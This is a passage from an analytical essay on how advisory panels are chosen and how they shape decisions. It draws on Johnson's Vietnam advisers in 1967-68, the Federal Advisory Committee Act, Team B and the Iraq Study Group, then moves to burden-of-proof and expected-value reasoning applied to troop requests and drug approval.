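In the discussion, McNamara read from a CIA document saying that the bombing did not prevent the existing level of infiltration into the South, and everyone agreed. Ball and Acheson wanted to offer a bombing halt in exchange for less pressure across the demilitarised zone between North and South. Douglas Dillon's questions were mainly about escalation, such as mining the harbours and hitting the dikes. Dean warned that Communists would see eagerness to negotiate as weakness. Rostow saw "no sentiment for our pulling out of Vietnam".

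According to an editors' note to Rostow's memorandum, the group had last met in 1965. The note lists fourteen names for that year, including Maxwell Taylor, Cyrus Vance and McGeorge Bundy. Those three were serving officials in July 1965, so the list overstates how much the group of outside advisers stayed the same from one meeting to the next.

Rostow drafted five questions for the meeting with Johnson the next morning: whether the United States should do anything more in the South; whether to continue, increase or reduce the bombing of the North; whether to wait for Hanoi to negotiate; whether to get out of Vietnam; and how to unite the public behind the war. An aide was to tally each man's answers.

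Johnson apparently changed the order of the questions. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *2 November 1967 a muster of big kahunas*, a blog post about the meeting notes, reports that he first asked how to unite the country. That invited the members to think about how to sell the policy before considering whether to keep it. *This Day In History* reports that they told him to find ways to guide the press to show "the light at the end of the tunnel".

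They also rejected withdrawal. *November 2* (2006), another blog post, quotes Acheson as answering "Absolutely not", and Bundy as calling withdrawal "as impossible as it is undesirable". It describes the group as unanimous, but Ball remembered giving his usual dissent and having no allies in the room. Both accounts could be right if his dissent that day stopped short of withdrawal, as his bombing proposal had the night before.

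### The briefings of 25 March 1968

Rostow's questions for March were close to the November ones, but he added one about sending more troops. He also reworded the question about leaving to ask whether the United States should "get out of Vietnam and leave it to the Communists", which made it harder to say yes. If anything, this makes the members' shift more striking. But at the March meeting Bundy summarised the group's opinions and the others then spoke more or less freely, so there are no matching sets of answers to compare.

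Clifford, now secretary of defence, spoke first, over dinner at the State Department. He outlined three choices: expanding the war, "muddling along", or reducing the American role by cutting back the bombing and ground operations. He already leaned towards the third when he presented them to the members, having proposed a partial bombing halt to Johnson three days earlier.

After dinner they went to the department's Operations Center for three briefings. Nobody has found a record of that evening, so the details come mainly from participants' memoirs and later histories, which the Office of the Historian summarises. General William DePuy, who worked for the Joint Chiefs, described the military outlook after Tet as encouraging. Carver, who covered pacification and enemy strength, was less hopeful and said the problems on the civil side of the war would be harder to overcome than expected.

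Philip Habib, a deputy assistant secretary of state, was the gloomiest. He called South Vietnam's political situation dire and said the United States could not win militarily. He wanted Washington to halt the bombing and then negotiate, so he gave the panel advice as well as information. By eleven o'clock most members favoured reducing American involvement.

Ball was delighted with the briefing. He was used to stylised presentations from the departments and the Pentagon, and thought people were "at long last telling the truth". He said Rostow complained that the briefing was very unfair. Taylor told Johnson that the briefers had "bent over backwards to balance the good and bad".

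The advisers could hardly check the briefers' claims in one evening, but they could compare one briefer with another. In 1965 they had heard from senior officials defending a common policy. The State and Defense Departments planned the March 1968 briefings, but the speakers came from three organisations, ranked below the people who had made the policy, and disagreed with one another. When a general calls the outlook encouraging and a diplomat calls the war unwinnable, a panel can start its questions there.

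Carver and DePuy briefed Johnson on 27 March, but he did not get quite the same comparison. Wheeler and General Abrams also took part, and the list of those present does not include Habib, whose briefing had been the most pessimistic.

### Goldberg's arithmetic

Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, questioned DePuy's figures. Clifford later recalled the exchange in his memoirs. Goldberg asked for the normal ratio of wounded to killed, and DePuy said that three to one would be a conservative estimate for the Vietnamese. He put the enemy's "effectives", or regular soldiers, at 230,000 or perhaps 240,000. Goldberg then worked out the losses implied by a report of 80,000 enemy dead:

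80,000 killed + (3 × 80,000) wounded = 320,000 casualties

In that case, he wanted to know, who "the hell" was left to fight?

This test of consistency showed that the figures did not fit together without some further explanation, but not which of them was wrong. They are not strictly contradictory, because DePuy was describing the enemy's strength after the losses. An army that had lost 320,000 men and still had 230,000 would have started with 550,000, if none of the wounded had returned and no replacements had arrived. But wounded men return to their units, and Abrams told Johnson the next morning that the enemy was sending replacements for 70,000 men lost since Tet began.

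If fewer than about two men were wounded for each man killed, total casualties would have been smaller than the force DePuy described. On 27 March, according to the notes, Abrams used a very different ratio, saying that for every man counted dead the enemy "loses 1/3 to injury". He probably meant men who would never fight again. On that basis, 80,000 deaths would mean a permanent loss of about 107,000, which a force the size DePuy described might survive with enough recruits.

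Other figures from that meeting look worse. The notes put the attacking force at 85,000 men and its dead at 42,000. Even if only one man was wounded for each man killed, 84,000 of the 85,000 attackers would have been casualties.

The count of the dead was in dispute. Abrams said the CIA complained that the military counted cab drivers, messengers and couriers as enemy troops. If the 80,000 included such people and DePuy's 230,000 did not, Goldberg was comparing two different populations. But the notes also say the count left out the results of B-52 and tactical air strikes, so it could have been too low in that respect.

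Several of the possible explanations would have weakened the case for sending more troops. If the body count was inflated, American forces had done less damage than they claimed. If the enemy was quickly replacing its losses, killing more of its soldiers might not end the war. But a lower ratio of wounded to killed would have made DePuy's figures fit without showing much about who was winning. Goldberg had found a good reason to check the briefing, but he had not shown that the war was lost. He needed no secret papers, since he only multiplied the briefer's own numbers, and other panels could easily do the same.

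### Acheson's inquiry

Acheson had made up his mind before he heard any of this. In February and March he carried out his own inquiry into the war. He held no office, but Johnson gave him access across the government. Rostow's *Memorandum for the Record* (1968) summarises the proposal Acheson took to lunch with Johnson on 14 March. The editors' note adds an account of the conversation from Douglas Brinkley's biography of Acheson.

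According to Brinkley, Acheson had concluded that the public would never support the large reinforcement the generals wanted, so the United States had to end the war as soon as feasible. When Johnson told him that the generals were still hopeful, Acheson warned Johnson that he was "being led down the garden path". Acheson plainly distrusted the official briefings Johnson was getting.

He proposed a study by the "brightest and ablest" civilians and officers in the government. They would carefully review the facts of the past year in Vietnam, including Tet, then judge how much to expect from South Vietnam's government and army, and what had succeeded or failed against the North. After that, the United States would begin to disengage gradually, over whatever period seemed appropriate.

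The proposal fixed disengagement as the outcome before the study began but left its speed open. That is an odd way to commission a factual review, though Acheson may have felt he had already done enough of the factual work himself. His inquiry had an advantage over the panel's because he had weeks and could look for his own sources. But the other members could not easily check how one man had reached his conclusions, and he was the most senior person in the room when they met.

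### What changed the advice

The Tet offensive is the obvious explanation, though people drew opposite lessons from it. It came after the group's November meeting, and in March Bundy told Johnson that the picture was no longer so hopeful, particularly in the countryside. Rostow, however, had told Johnson in early February that the offensive could shorten the war if the American and South Vietnamese side did its job well. Ginsburgh writes that the public saw Tet very differently from Johnson and his key advisers, and that Johnson urged his people in Saigon and Washington to get the word out but they failed. By late March many of the outside advisers were closer to the public's view than to Rostow's. Their November advice to emphasise good news may have contributed to the problem, since each claim of progress made the attacks harder to explain.

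Dillon gave the best evidence that franker briefers mattered. In November he asked about mines and dikes, but on 26 March he said that the previous night's briefing had led him to conclude "we cannot achieve a military victory". Yet Acheson had reached much the same conclusion at least eleven days before that briefing. Carver briefed the group in both November and March, so he may have been gloomier in March because he had become more candid, or only because the situation had worsened. The advisers of 1965 had also heard a fairly bleak account of the war and recommended more troops anyway.

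Acheson and Vance talked more about politics at home. Acheson told Johnson that American reactions limited the time available, and wanted a change of course by late summer. Vance feared that without quick action the public mood might force a withdrawal. The group had already worried about domestic support in November, but most members then wanted to rebuild it. By March several had apparently decided that nobody could rebuild it in time.

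The same briefings had not discouraged Taylor, who also disagreed about the public. He was sure that the election worried everyone, and complained that the group had not discussed how to improve opinion at home, which had been its main subject in November. He found the country more discouraged than a year earlier, but still thought Americans would do what was necessary if the government explained why. Taylor was also working for Johnson and had more reason than most to defend the policy. That may explain why he was unmoved, but he could still have been right about what the briefers said.

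Changes in membership account for part of the shift. Vance, Goldberg and General Matthew Ridgway had not been at the November meeting. Vance wanted to disengage, and both he and Goldberg wanted to stop the bombing at once. Of the ten men who attended both meetings, Acheson, Dean, Dillon and Bundy had reversed their advice. Ball had been against the war all along. Taylor, Murphy, Bradley and Fortas still opposed disengaging, and Lodge wanted to use American forces differently.

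Even those reversals may not all have been changes of belief, since an adviser's public or official position can differ from his private one for years. According to Ball, Clifford privately warned Johnson in 1965 that the war would destroy his administration, argued against a bombing pause at the end of that year, and later said that his own views had never changed.

Comparing the three meetings cannot separate the effects of these causes, because most of them changed together between November and March. Johnson did not separate them either. On 22 March he told Senator Richard Russell that sentiment had shifted since Tet, then listed Eugene McCarthy's result in New Hampshire, Robert Kennedy's campaign, criticism from Congress, the government's own review of the war and the leaks. Tet had helped bring about several of these and had also given the briefers worse news to report. The 1965 meeting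 is little help as a comparison, because most of the members were different and the United States had far fewer troops in Vietnam.

The individual cases rule out the simplest explanation, that the briefings alone changed the advisers' minds. Taylor heard the briefings and did not change his mind, and Acheson changed his before he heard them. Most of the thirteen members had also spent an evening listening to one another before they advised Johnson, so their views were not independent evidence of what the briefings did. Nobody seems to have recorded what each of them thought before dinner on 25 March, which would have been the easiest way to find out how much the briefings had changed their views.

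## Who chooses the panel, and how far does the choice decide the verdict?

Twelve days before he met the Wise Men, Johnson rejected Senator Robert Kennedy's proposal for a commission to re-examine Vietnam policy. Kennedy had let Johnson know that he would stay out of the presidential race if he got the commission. Much of the dispute was over who would sit on it and who would choose its members.

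### Kennedy's proposed commission

Richard Daley, the mayor of Chicago and a powerful Democrat, promoted the idea to both men. Beschloss, in *Presidents listen to blue-ribbon panels—sometimes*, says the idea was Daley's and that he hoped it would unite the party before the election. The talks took place in March 1968 according to the records, not in January as Beschloss writes. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen saw Johnson on 11 March, and Daley and Johnson spoke by telephone several times on 13 March. Daley urged Johnson in the afternoon call to include critics of the war, according to the LBJ Library's catalogue entry for *Telephone conversation # 12810*.

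Johnson was willing to consider a panel. In *Lyndon B. Johnson and Richard J. Daley on 13 March 1968*, Germany, Hemmer and colleagues transcribe a call late that night in which Johnson suggested "about five good men that are not wedded to any viewpoint". He mentioned McGeorge Bundy, and perhaps even Sorensen, as possible members. But he wanted to work out the names with Clifford, Rusk and the CIA. Rusk had been secretary of state since 1961, so he would have helped pick the people reviewing his own work.

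Kennedy wanted a different membership. On 14 March he and Sorensen met Clifford at the Pentagon. The Office of the Historian reports that Kennedy suggested a commission of himself and nine others, who would direct it toward changing the course of the war. Beschloss says the talks broke down when Kennedy insisted that known opponents of the war dominate the panel, starting with Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. In *Washington Wavers on Vietnam Strategy*, Downs (1968) told ABC's audience that the commission was meant to prove Johnson's policies "all wrong". Kennedy admitted proposing it but said the published reports distorted his offer. The official account rests on the administration's own files, so it may be unfair to him.

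Johnson told Clifford that accepting the proposal would "appear to be a political deal". That evening, one of his aides told Sorensen that Hanoi would also take the announcement as a sign of weakness, and that it would seem to undercut the people working on the war at the State and Defense Departments. Johnson had also told Daley that he would not appoint a committee to investigate his secretary of state, or to make a judgement that belonged to the commander in chief.

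Johnson gave another reason only to Daley. In 1967 he had set up a commission on that summer's riots under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. It had recommended far more spending than he thought he could fund, and Kennedy was now attacking him for not following its advice. With a commission, Johnson complained, "you get more than you can do anything about". He exaggerated the Kerner commission's proposals, claiming that it called for putting two and a half million people on the federal payroll, when it had proposed one million public jobs and one million private ones. He had also concluded that choosing the chairman did not settle who ran a commission. He had picked Kerner, but in his view John Lindsay, the mayor of New York, had taken charge.

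Each man had good reason to distrust the other's list. Kennedy was about to run against Johnson and wanted a seat on the panel that would judge Johnson's policy, while Johnson wanted the officials who had made the policy to help choose the panel. Neither seems to have suggested letting Congress or another third party pick the members, which would have partly answered both complaints.

The panel that Johnson did consult avoided most of what he had objected to, because he chose its members, it met in private, and it was not the result of a bargain. Most of the members still told him things he did not want to hear, so choosing them had not let him control their advice.

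### The other terms of a review

Someone who appoints a panel may be able to tilt the result just by leaving out two or three people who would ask awkward questions, without filling it with loyalists. If each side appoints half the members, the panel will probably deadlock or settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

The question put to a panel can bias the result further. Kennedy's commission would have begun from the conclusion that the war must change course. Johnson's five men were to look for "a better solution or any new ideas". This was fairer, but it did not require them to decide whether Westmoreland had justified his request. A question that broad also allows members to recommend whatever they already favoured.

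A request can also become a test of the person who made it. Johnson told Daley that he would either support Westmoreland or fire him, but would not turn him down. A leader who thinks this way will see a panel's "no" as a vote of no confidence in the commander, and members who admire the commander may hesitate to give it. A charter that asks what the extra force would achieve makes it easier to refuse the troops without dismissing the general.

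If the requester's staff chooses the papers, a poor selection can mislead even careful members. Secret evidence also narrows the membership, because the people who can get access to it quickly are mostly serving or former officials. A panel with full access but no time to read ten thousand pages will rely on whoever offers to explain them.

Staff can influence a panel's verdict because busy members usually argue over a draft written by staff, who have already decided which findings come first and which go in an appendix. Staff on loan from the requester's organisation will have to go back to it, so they may be reluctant to criticise the request. A panel that hires its own staff avoids this problem, but it takes longer to start, and its employees may have strong opinions about the subject.

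A very short deadline favours the requester, whose figures are ready, while a very long one lets the decider put off an unpleasant choice or make it before the panel reports. The order of decisions also matters. Johnson told Daley that he hoped to decide over the weekend how many men he could give Westmoreland, and that Clifford would reassess the whole war once the emergency needs had been met. The wider review would then have started from a larger commitment.

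Rules about dissent affect the wording of a panel's report. When a panel must be unanimous, one member who holds out can obtain a qualification that later becomes the most useful sentence in the report. When members vote and record their reasons, the decision-maker can see how divided they were, but can also quote the minority and ignore the rest. An oral summary is worse than either because people who heard it may disagree about what was said, as Johnson and Lodge did in March 1968.

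Publishing the report puts pressure on the panel's members as well as on the person making the decision. Some members will soften their criticism to avoid helping the enemy or the other party, and others will sharpen it to help that party. A leader who knows the report will be public has more reason to choose members whose conclusions are easy to predict.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. It was the first law to require balanced membership and public meetings for advisory committees. *The Federal Advisory Committee System* traces the Act to hearings in 1970 and 1971 on problems with unbalanced committees.

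The statute's text on govinfo requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do, with provisions to ensure that its advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". These rules are addressed to congressional committees drafting a law to create a panel, and a later clause extends them to presidents and agency heads "to the extent they are applicable". The Act gives no formula for balance, so a secretary who appoints four supporters of a policy and one mild critic can claim to have complied, and someone else would have to show why that was unfair.

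Other provisions are more concrete:

- An agency head who sets up a committee without specific authority from Congress or the president must formally record that it is in the public interest, after consulting the General Services Administration, and announce it in the Federal Register.
- The committee must have adequate staff, quarters and money. An agency may supply the staff, so the Act does not guarantee a panel people of its own.
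- If a presidential committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the government proposes to do about it, or why it will do nothing.

The last of these would have irritated Johnson, who was already hearing from Kennedy about a report he could not afford to carry out.

Presidents have added their own rules. In 2010 Barack Obama told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees. That removed some people with a financial stake, though executives whose firms employed lobbyists could still serve.

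The Act has wide exemptions for national security. It does not apply to committees that the CIA or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses. Since 2010 it has also exempted committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director decides that they cannot comply for reasons of national security. Committees that the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Public Administration creates fall outside the general definition, though a separate section covers them. State and local advisory groups are exempt, and Congress can exempt a committee in the law that creates it. The Defense Department has no such exemption, so a defence secretary who convened outsiders to examine a troop request would normally have to follow the Act, even if most of the meetings were closed.

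*Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), puts the number of federal advisory committees at about 1,000 in any year. In 2011, 469 committees were not required by statute, 41 per cent fewer than in 1993. Nobody can closely monitor the balance of that many memberships, and enforcement often depends on an outsider willing to sue.

In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five scientists for a Climate Working Group, shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the sixth National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The group's report, published in July, departed from the broad scientific consensus and questioned how severe global warming was. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working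 Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that the group was part of an effort to undo the government's formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued. The government first claimed an exception for groups that meet to "exchange facts or information", which Judge William Young rejected in September (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules*, 2025). The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered the Energy Department to hand over the group's records within two weeks. A government lawyer said there were "really no concessions" he would like to present (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*), but the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) told the court that the department had conceded liability.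 Young ruled on 30 January 2026 that the department had broken the law.

The plaintiffs obtained records and a judgment, but by then the report had been public for six months, which gave anyone who wanted to cite it plenty of time. The ruling also concerned how Wright had set up and run the group. A balanced committee that met in public might have written a better report, or the same five scientists might have formed its majority.

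### Three reviews that leaders did not control

The best-known American reviews of military questions do not show that outsiders' advice is usually more cautious than the leader's own plans, which we would expect if outsiders reliably restrained leaders.

| Review | Who chose the members | What they advised or found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither Committee, 1957 | Eisenhower's administration and the committee's leaders | A much larger military and shelter programme | Eisenhower accepted a small part |
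| Team B, 1976 | The CIA, with its leader's help, under pressure from a White House advisory board | The CIA had underrated Soviet aims | Official estimates grew gloomier, and the dispute continued |
| Iraq Study Group, 2006 | Its two chairmen, one from each party | A shift to training and a gradual reduction in combat forces | Bush sent more troops |

#### The Gaither Committee

In early 1957 the Federal Civil Defense Administration asked for a national shelter system costing more than $30 billion. President Dwight Eisenhower was wary of the expense and had a committee of outsiders examine the idea. Its leader was H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the boards of the Ford Foundation and of RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. When Gaither fell ill, Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, and William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defence, took over.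 John McCloy and Robert Lovett, who would both advise Johnson in 1965, sat on an advisory panel to the committee.

Eisenhower had asked about ways to protect civilians. The members decided they could not judge shelters without also judging the bombers and missiles meant to deter an attack. That was reasonable, but it turned a review of one agency's request into a review of Eisenhower's whole defence policy. Many members came from weapons laboratories, defence firms or earlier studies of air defence, and they were more likely to notice gaps in weaponry than excessive spending.

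They delivered their report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, on 7 November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The panel was supposed to examine one expensive request, but its report proposed a larger one, about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. About $19 billion of this had the highest priority and would go mainly to strengthening American striking forces and protecting them from surprise attack. The other $25 billion, mostly for fallout shelters, had lower priority. The total came to nearly $9 billion a year, when the military budget was about $38 billion.

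Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme and most of the report's other recommendations, but he sped up some missile programmes and measures to disperse bombers and keep more of them on alert. In December the *Washington Post* published the report's alarming conclusions. Lyndon Johnson, then leader of the Senate's Democrats, asked for the document, and Eisenhower refused, saying that advisers need confidentiality to speak frankly. The leak helped spread belief in a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy used in his 1960 campaign.

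The committee had warned that the Soviet Union might have enough long-range missiles by 1959 to destroy American bombers on the ground. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. Eisenhower's restraint on missile numbers looks much better in hindsight than the outsiders' alarm. The outsiders had a stronger case on the bombers. Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes how Sprague discovered, by going to see the bomber force himself, that hardly any of the planes could have taken off in the warning time available. The administration acted on his finding.

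#### Team B

By the mid-1970s some critics thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet strategic forces. They had reason to complain, because the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had shown in 1974 that American estimates in the 1960s repeatedly understated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the White House, proposed that a rival team examine the same secret evidence as the CIA. William Colby, the agency's director, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

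There were three rival teams. One dealt with missile accuracy and another with low-altitude air defence. The third, which became famous as "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. According to its own report, the organisers deliberately chose people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the intelligence agencies did. Its members included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

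Team B's one-sidedness can reasonably be defended, because its task was to make the best case against an estimate that the whole CIA already backed. A defence lawyer is one-sided too, but the judge also hears the other side. When newspapers reported Team B's conclusions in December 1976, many readers took them as the finding of independent experts. A Senate committee criticised the team's narrow range of opinion in 1978. The Advisory Committee Act offered no protection against a one-sided panel, because it exempts committees that the CIA sets up.

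Pipes's team said the CIA had misread Soviet motives by assuming that Moscow thought about nuclear war as Washington did. The team believed Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. It made some predictions that could later be checked, including that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, in her 1993 article "Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment", gives the real figure as 235. The team also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway, an inference that is very hard to disprove.

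Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, later concluded that nearly all of the team's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections consistently exaggerated the danger. Pipes defended the work in *Commentary* in 1986, arguing that the team's job had been to interpret Soviet strategy and that Soviet doctrine did treat nuclear war as winnable. He has a point that an error in counting bombers does not settle a question about motives, but the measurable errors were in the direction the members had leaned before they started.

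That winter's official estimate was gloomier than earlier ones. It is uncertain how far Team B caused this, since the CIA's analysts were also reacting to new Soviet missiles. Pipes and Nitze later campaigned for stronger defences and then served under Ronald Reagan.

Choosing members by their opinions seems to have mattered most on the question of intentions, where the same evidence could support several readings. A preferred answer about a missile's accuracy is harder to reach, though not impossible. An appointer also has to know what people think about the particular question, because a general reputation can mislead. Nitze had helped to write the Gaither report and was known for his alarm about Soviet power, yet as deputy secretary of defence in March 1968 he refused to defend Johnson's Vietnam policy before the Senate. According to his memoirs, which the Office of the Historian cites,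 he disagreed with the recommendations of Clifford's task force and offered to resign.

#### The Iraq Study Group and the surge

The Iraq Study Group came closer than either of these to the balance that the 1972 Act describes. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, proposed it. Congress paid for it, and George W. Bush's administration accepted it in March 2006, when the war in Iraq was going badly. James Baker, a Republican former secretary of state, and Lee Hamilton, a Democratic former congressman, led a group with five members from each party. Expert working groups helped them, and they had nearly nine months to finish. One member, Robert Gates, left when Bush nominated him as secretary of defence.

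All ten members signed the report of 6 December 2006. It contained 79 recommendations, including talks with Iran and Syria and a shift from combat to training Iraqi forces. According to the report, American combat brigades not needed to protect other forces could leave Iraq by the first quarter of 2008, unless security changed unexpectedly.

The members rejected an increase of 100,000 to 200,000 troops because the United States did not have enough forces to sustain it. They also said sustained increases would not resolve the main cause of the violence, the lack of reconciliation among Iraqis. But they added that they could "support a short-term redeployment or surge of American combat forces to stabilize Baghdad", or to speed up the training and equipping of Iraqi forces, "if the U.S. commander in Iraq determines that such steps would be effective". This sentence was not one of the 79 numbered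 recommendations. Bob Woodward's *The War Within* (2008) describes how Charles Robb, a former Marine and Johnson's son-in-law, pressed the group to consider a surge. The conditional wording allowed both Robb and colleagues who wanted to reduce the force to sign the same document.

On 10 January 2007 Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 extra troops, most of them to Baghdad. The Study Group had neither recommended this nor ruled it out, but Bush had adopted as his main policy what the group had treated as an exception. Supporters of the surge could quote the sentence containing that exception, though opponents could quote almost everything around it.

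The condition about the commander also turned out to be weak, because it made the Study Group's support depend on the opinion of an official whom the president could replace. General George Casey, who held the post when the group reported, doubted that a large reinforcement would help and would accept only a much smaller one. Bush replaced him with General David Petraeus, who supported the full plan. Presidents are entitled to change commanders, and a new strategy may need a new general.

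Bush also sought advice from other outsiders. On 11 December, five days after the report appeared, he met three retired generals, Jack Keane, Barry McCaffrey and Wayne Downing, and two scholars, Eliot Cohen and Stephen Biddle. Keane was working with Frederick Kagan of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, on a plan for a larger and longer surge. He argued for more troops at the meeting, but the *Washington Post* reported the next day that others there doubted the idea.

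A leader who dislikes one panel's advice can nearly always find another expert who recommends something else, and Keane and Kagan gave Bush a detailed alternative when he needed one. That does not prove he only wanted agreement. His staff had begun reviewing the strategy before the Study Group reported, and a president about to commit thousands of soldiers ought to hear more than one opinion. If he had only wanted approval, he would also have had little reason to invite people who might speak against the plan in front of him.

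## Who should have to prove the case, and how strongly?

In March 1968, McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson that the burden of proof rested with those urging more troops. He did not say how sure Johnson should be before agreeing, or who had to supply the evidence. Panel members who have not settled these points can accept the same facts and still disagree about the verdict.

### What a burden of proof includes

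The burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence, and the burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence does not convince. The same side need not carry both. According to *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of evidence law, defendants in some American jurisdictions who claim self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. A panel could divide the burdens similarly. A critic who thinks a smaller force would be enough might have to offer some evidence, and the general would then have to show why it would not be.

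The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. EBSCO's *Burden of proof* describes a range from "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) in civil cases to "beyond a reasonable doubt" (generally taken to mean 90 to 95 per cent certainty) in criminal ones.

The default is what happens if nobody reaches a decision. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. If she had done nothing, the company could have started selling the drug. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a company could not sell a new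 drug until the FDA approved it.

If a request is refused when the panel gives no answer, its opponents have a reason to drag out the review, but if it is approved, the requester has a reason to hand over papers late.

### How the burden can decide the verdict

Suppose a panel thinks an expansion has a 60 per cent chance of success, and its charter requires 75 per cent certainty. The panel will reject the expansion if the requester must prove that it will succeed, but approve it if opponents must prove that it will fail, since the chance of failure is only 40 per cent. For any estimate between 25 and 75 per cent, the verdict depends only on who has the burden of proof. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the burden would matter only in an exact tie, so who must prove the case matters most when the standard is high.

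American certificate-of-need laws, for example, require hospitals to get a state's permission before they add capacity. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) discusses an earlier tally of statistical tests in which repeal improved matters in 51 per cent of cases and failed to improve them in 49 per cent. People who want the laws' supporters to justify them read such a tally as a case for repeal. But those who think reformers should justify changing laws that have existed for decades can read it as showing that repeal is about as likely to achieve nothing as to help. The percentages are shares of published tests, many of them weak, so they are not the odds that repeal would work in a particular state.

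### How sure the decider should be

The right standard depends on what the decider stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the chance that the larger effort succeeds. Success gains *B*, failure loses *L*, and refusal is worth zero. Approval is then worth, on average:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The decider should approve only if this is more than zero, which means that *pB* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

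*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If success would gain 100 and failure would lose 300, the probability of success, *p*, must exceed 300/400, or 0.75, to justify approving the request in full. At *p* = 0.6, the request will probably succeed, but approving it in full has an expected value of 60 − 120 = −60, so the decider should refuse.

The probability of success needed to approve a request depends only on the ratio of the potential loss to the potential gain. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the standard in civil courts. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9, close to the criminal standard. A single standard for every request would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The formula assumes that the decider cares only about the average result. A general who could lose an army, or a firm that could go bankrupt, may reasonably want a higher threshold.

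### When a first tranche helps

Suppose the requester can try the plan on a small scale first. If the plan is unsound, the trial reveals this at a loss of 30, and the decider stops. If it is sound, the decider goes on to the full gain of 100. With *p* still at 0.6, the tranche is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48

The same request was worth −60 as a single decision, and nobody has had to produce stronger evidence in advance. But this assumes that the trial catches every failure. If half of the failures pass it and go on to lose 300, the sum becomes:

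0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 300 = −6

It would then be slightly better for the decider to refuse. With these numbers, a trial that catches a share *d* of the failures is worth 108*d* − 60, so it must catch more than five-ninths of them (about 56 per cent) to be worth more than zero.

A trial works as a check only if the decision-maker stops when it fails. Escalation of commitment makes stopping difficult, because people will not want to waste the first tranche. It helps to write down beforehand which results would end the effort. Clifford's task force set only vague conditions for sending troops beyond the first 22,000, and supporters and opponents could easily have disagreed about whether those conditions had been met. The trial also has to resemble the full effort, since a small force may pacify one district only because the enemy has moved to the next.

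Trials can also wrongly stop sound plans. If a trial catches every failure but stops one in five sound plans at a loss of 30, its value falls from 48 to about 32.

Delay also reduces the value of a trial. A trial that catches three-quarters of failures is worth 21, but if waiting for the results loses 25, perhaps because the enemy gains ground or a competitor takes the market, its value drops to −4. Delay can make a tranche worse than approving the whole request. At *p* = 0.9, full approval is worth 60 and a perfect trial is worth 87, so the trial is better only if the delay loses less than 27. A tranche is most useful for a doubtful request whose failures show up early, before much has been committed.

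### Drug approval

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell a drug, which must give the FDA "substantial evidence" that the drug works. For decades, that usually meant two well-controlled clinical trials with positive results. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* explains that the agency wanted two because a single trial could succeed by chance.

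The value of a second drug trial depends on how many of the drugs tested are useless. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, shows in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) that various legal rules amount to a test of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a useful drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing a trial and a useless one has a 2.5 per cent chance. A pass is then 36 times as likely for a useful drug. If only one in ten of the drugs tested is useful, the odds before the trial are 1 to 9. One pass raises them to 36 to 9, an 80 per cent chance that the drug is useful, and a second independent pass raises that chance to more than 99 per cent. But a second trial with the same design flaw may repeat the first one's mistake.

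Asking for two trials was the FDA's practice more than a legal requirement. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one adequate trial with confirmatory evidence. In 2020, more than half of the 49 new medicines reached the market with only one pivotal trial (a main trial meant to support approval), according to BioPharma Dive.

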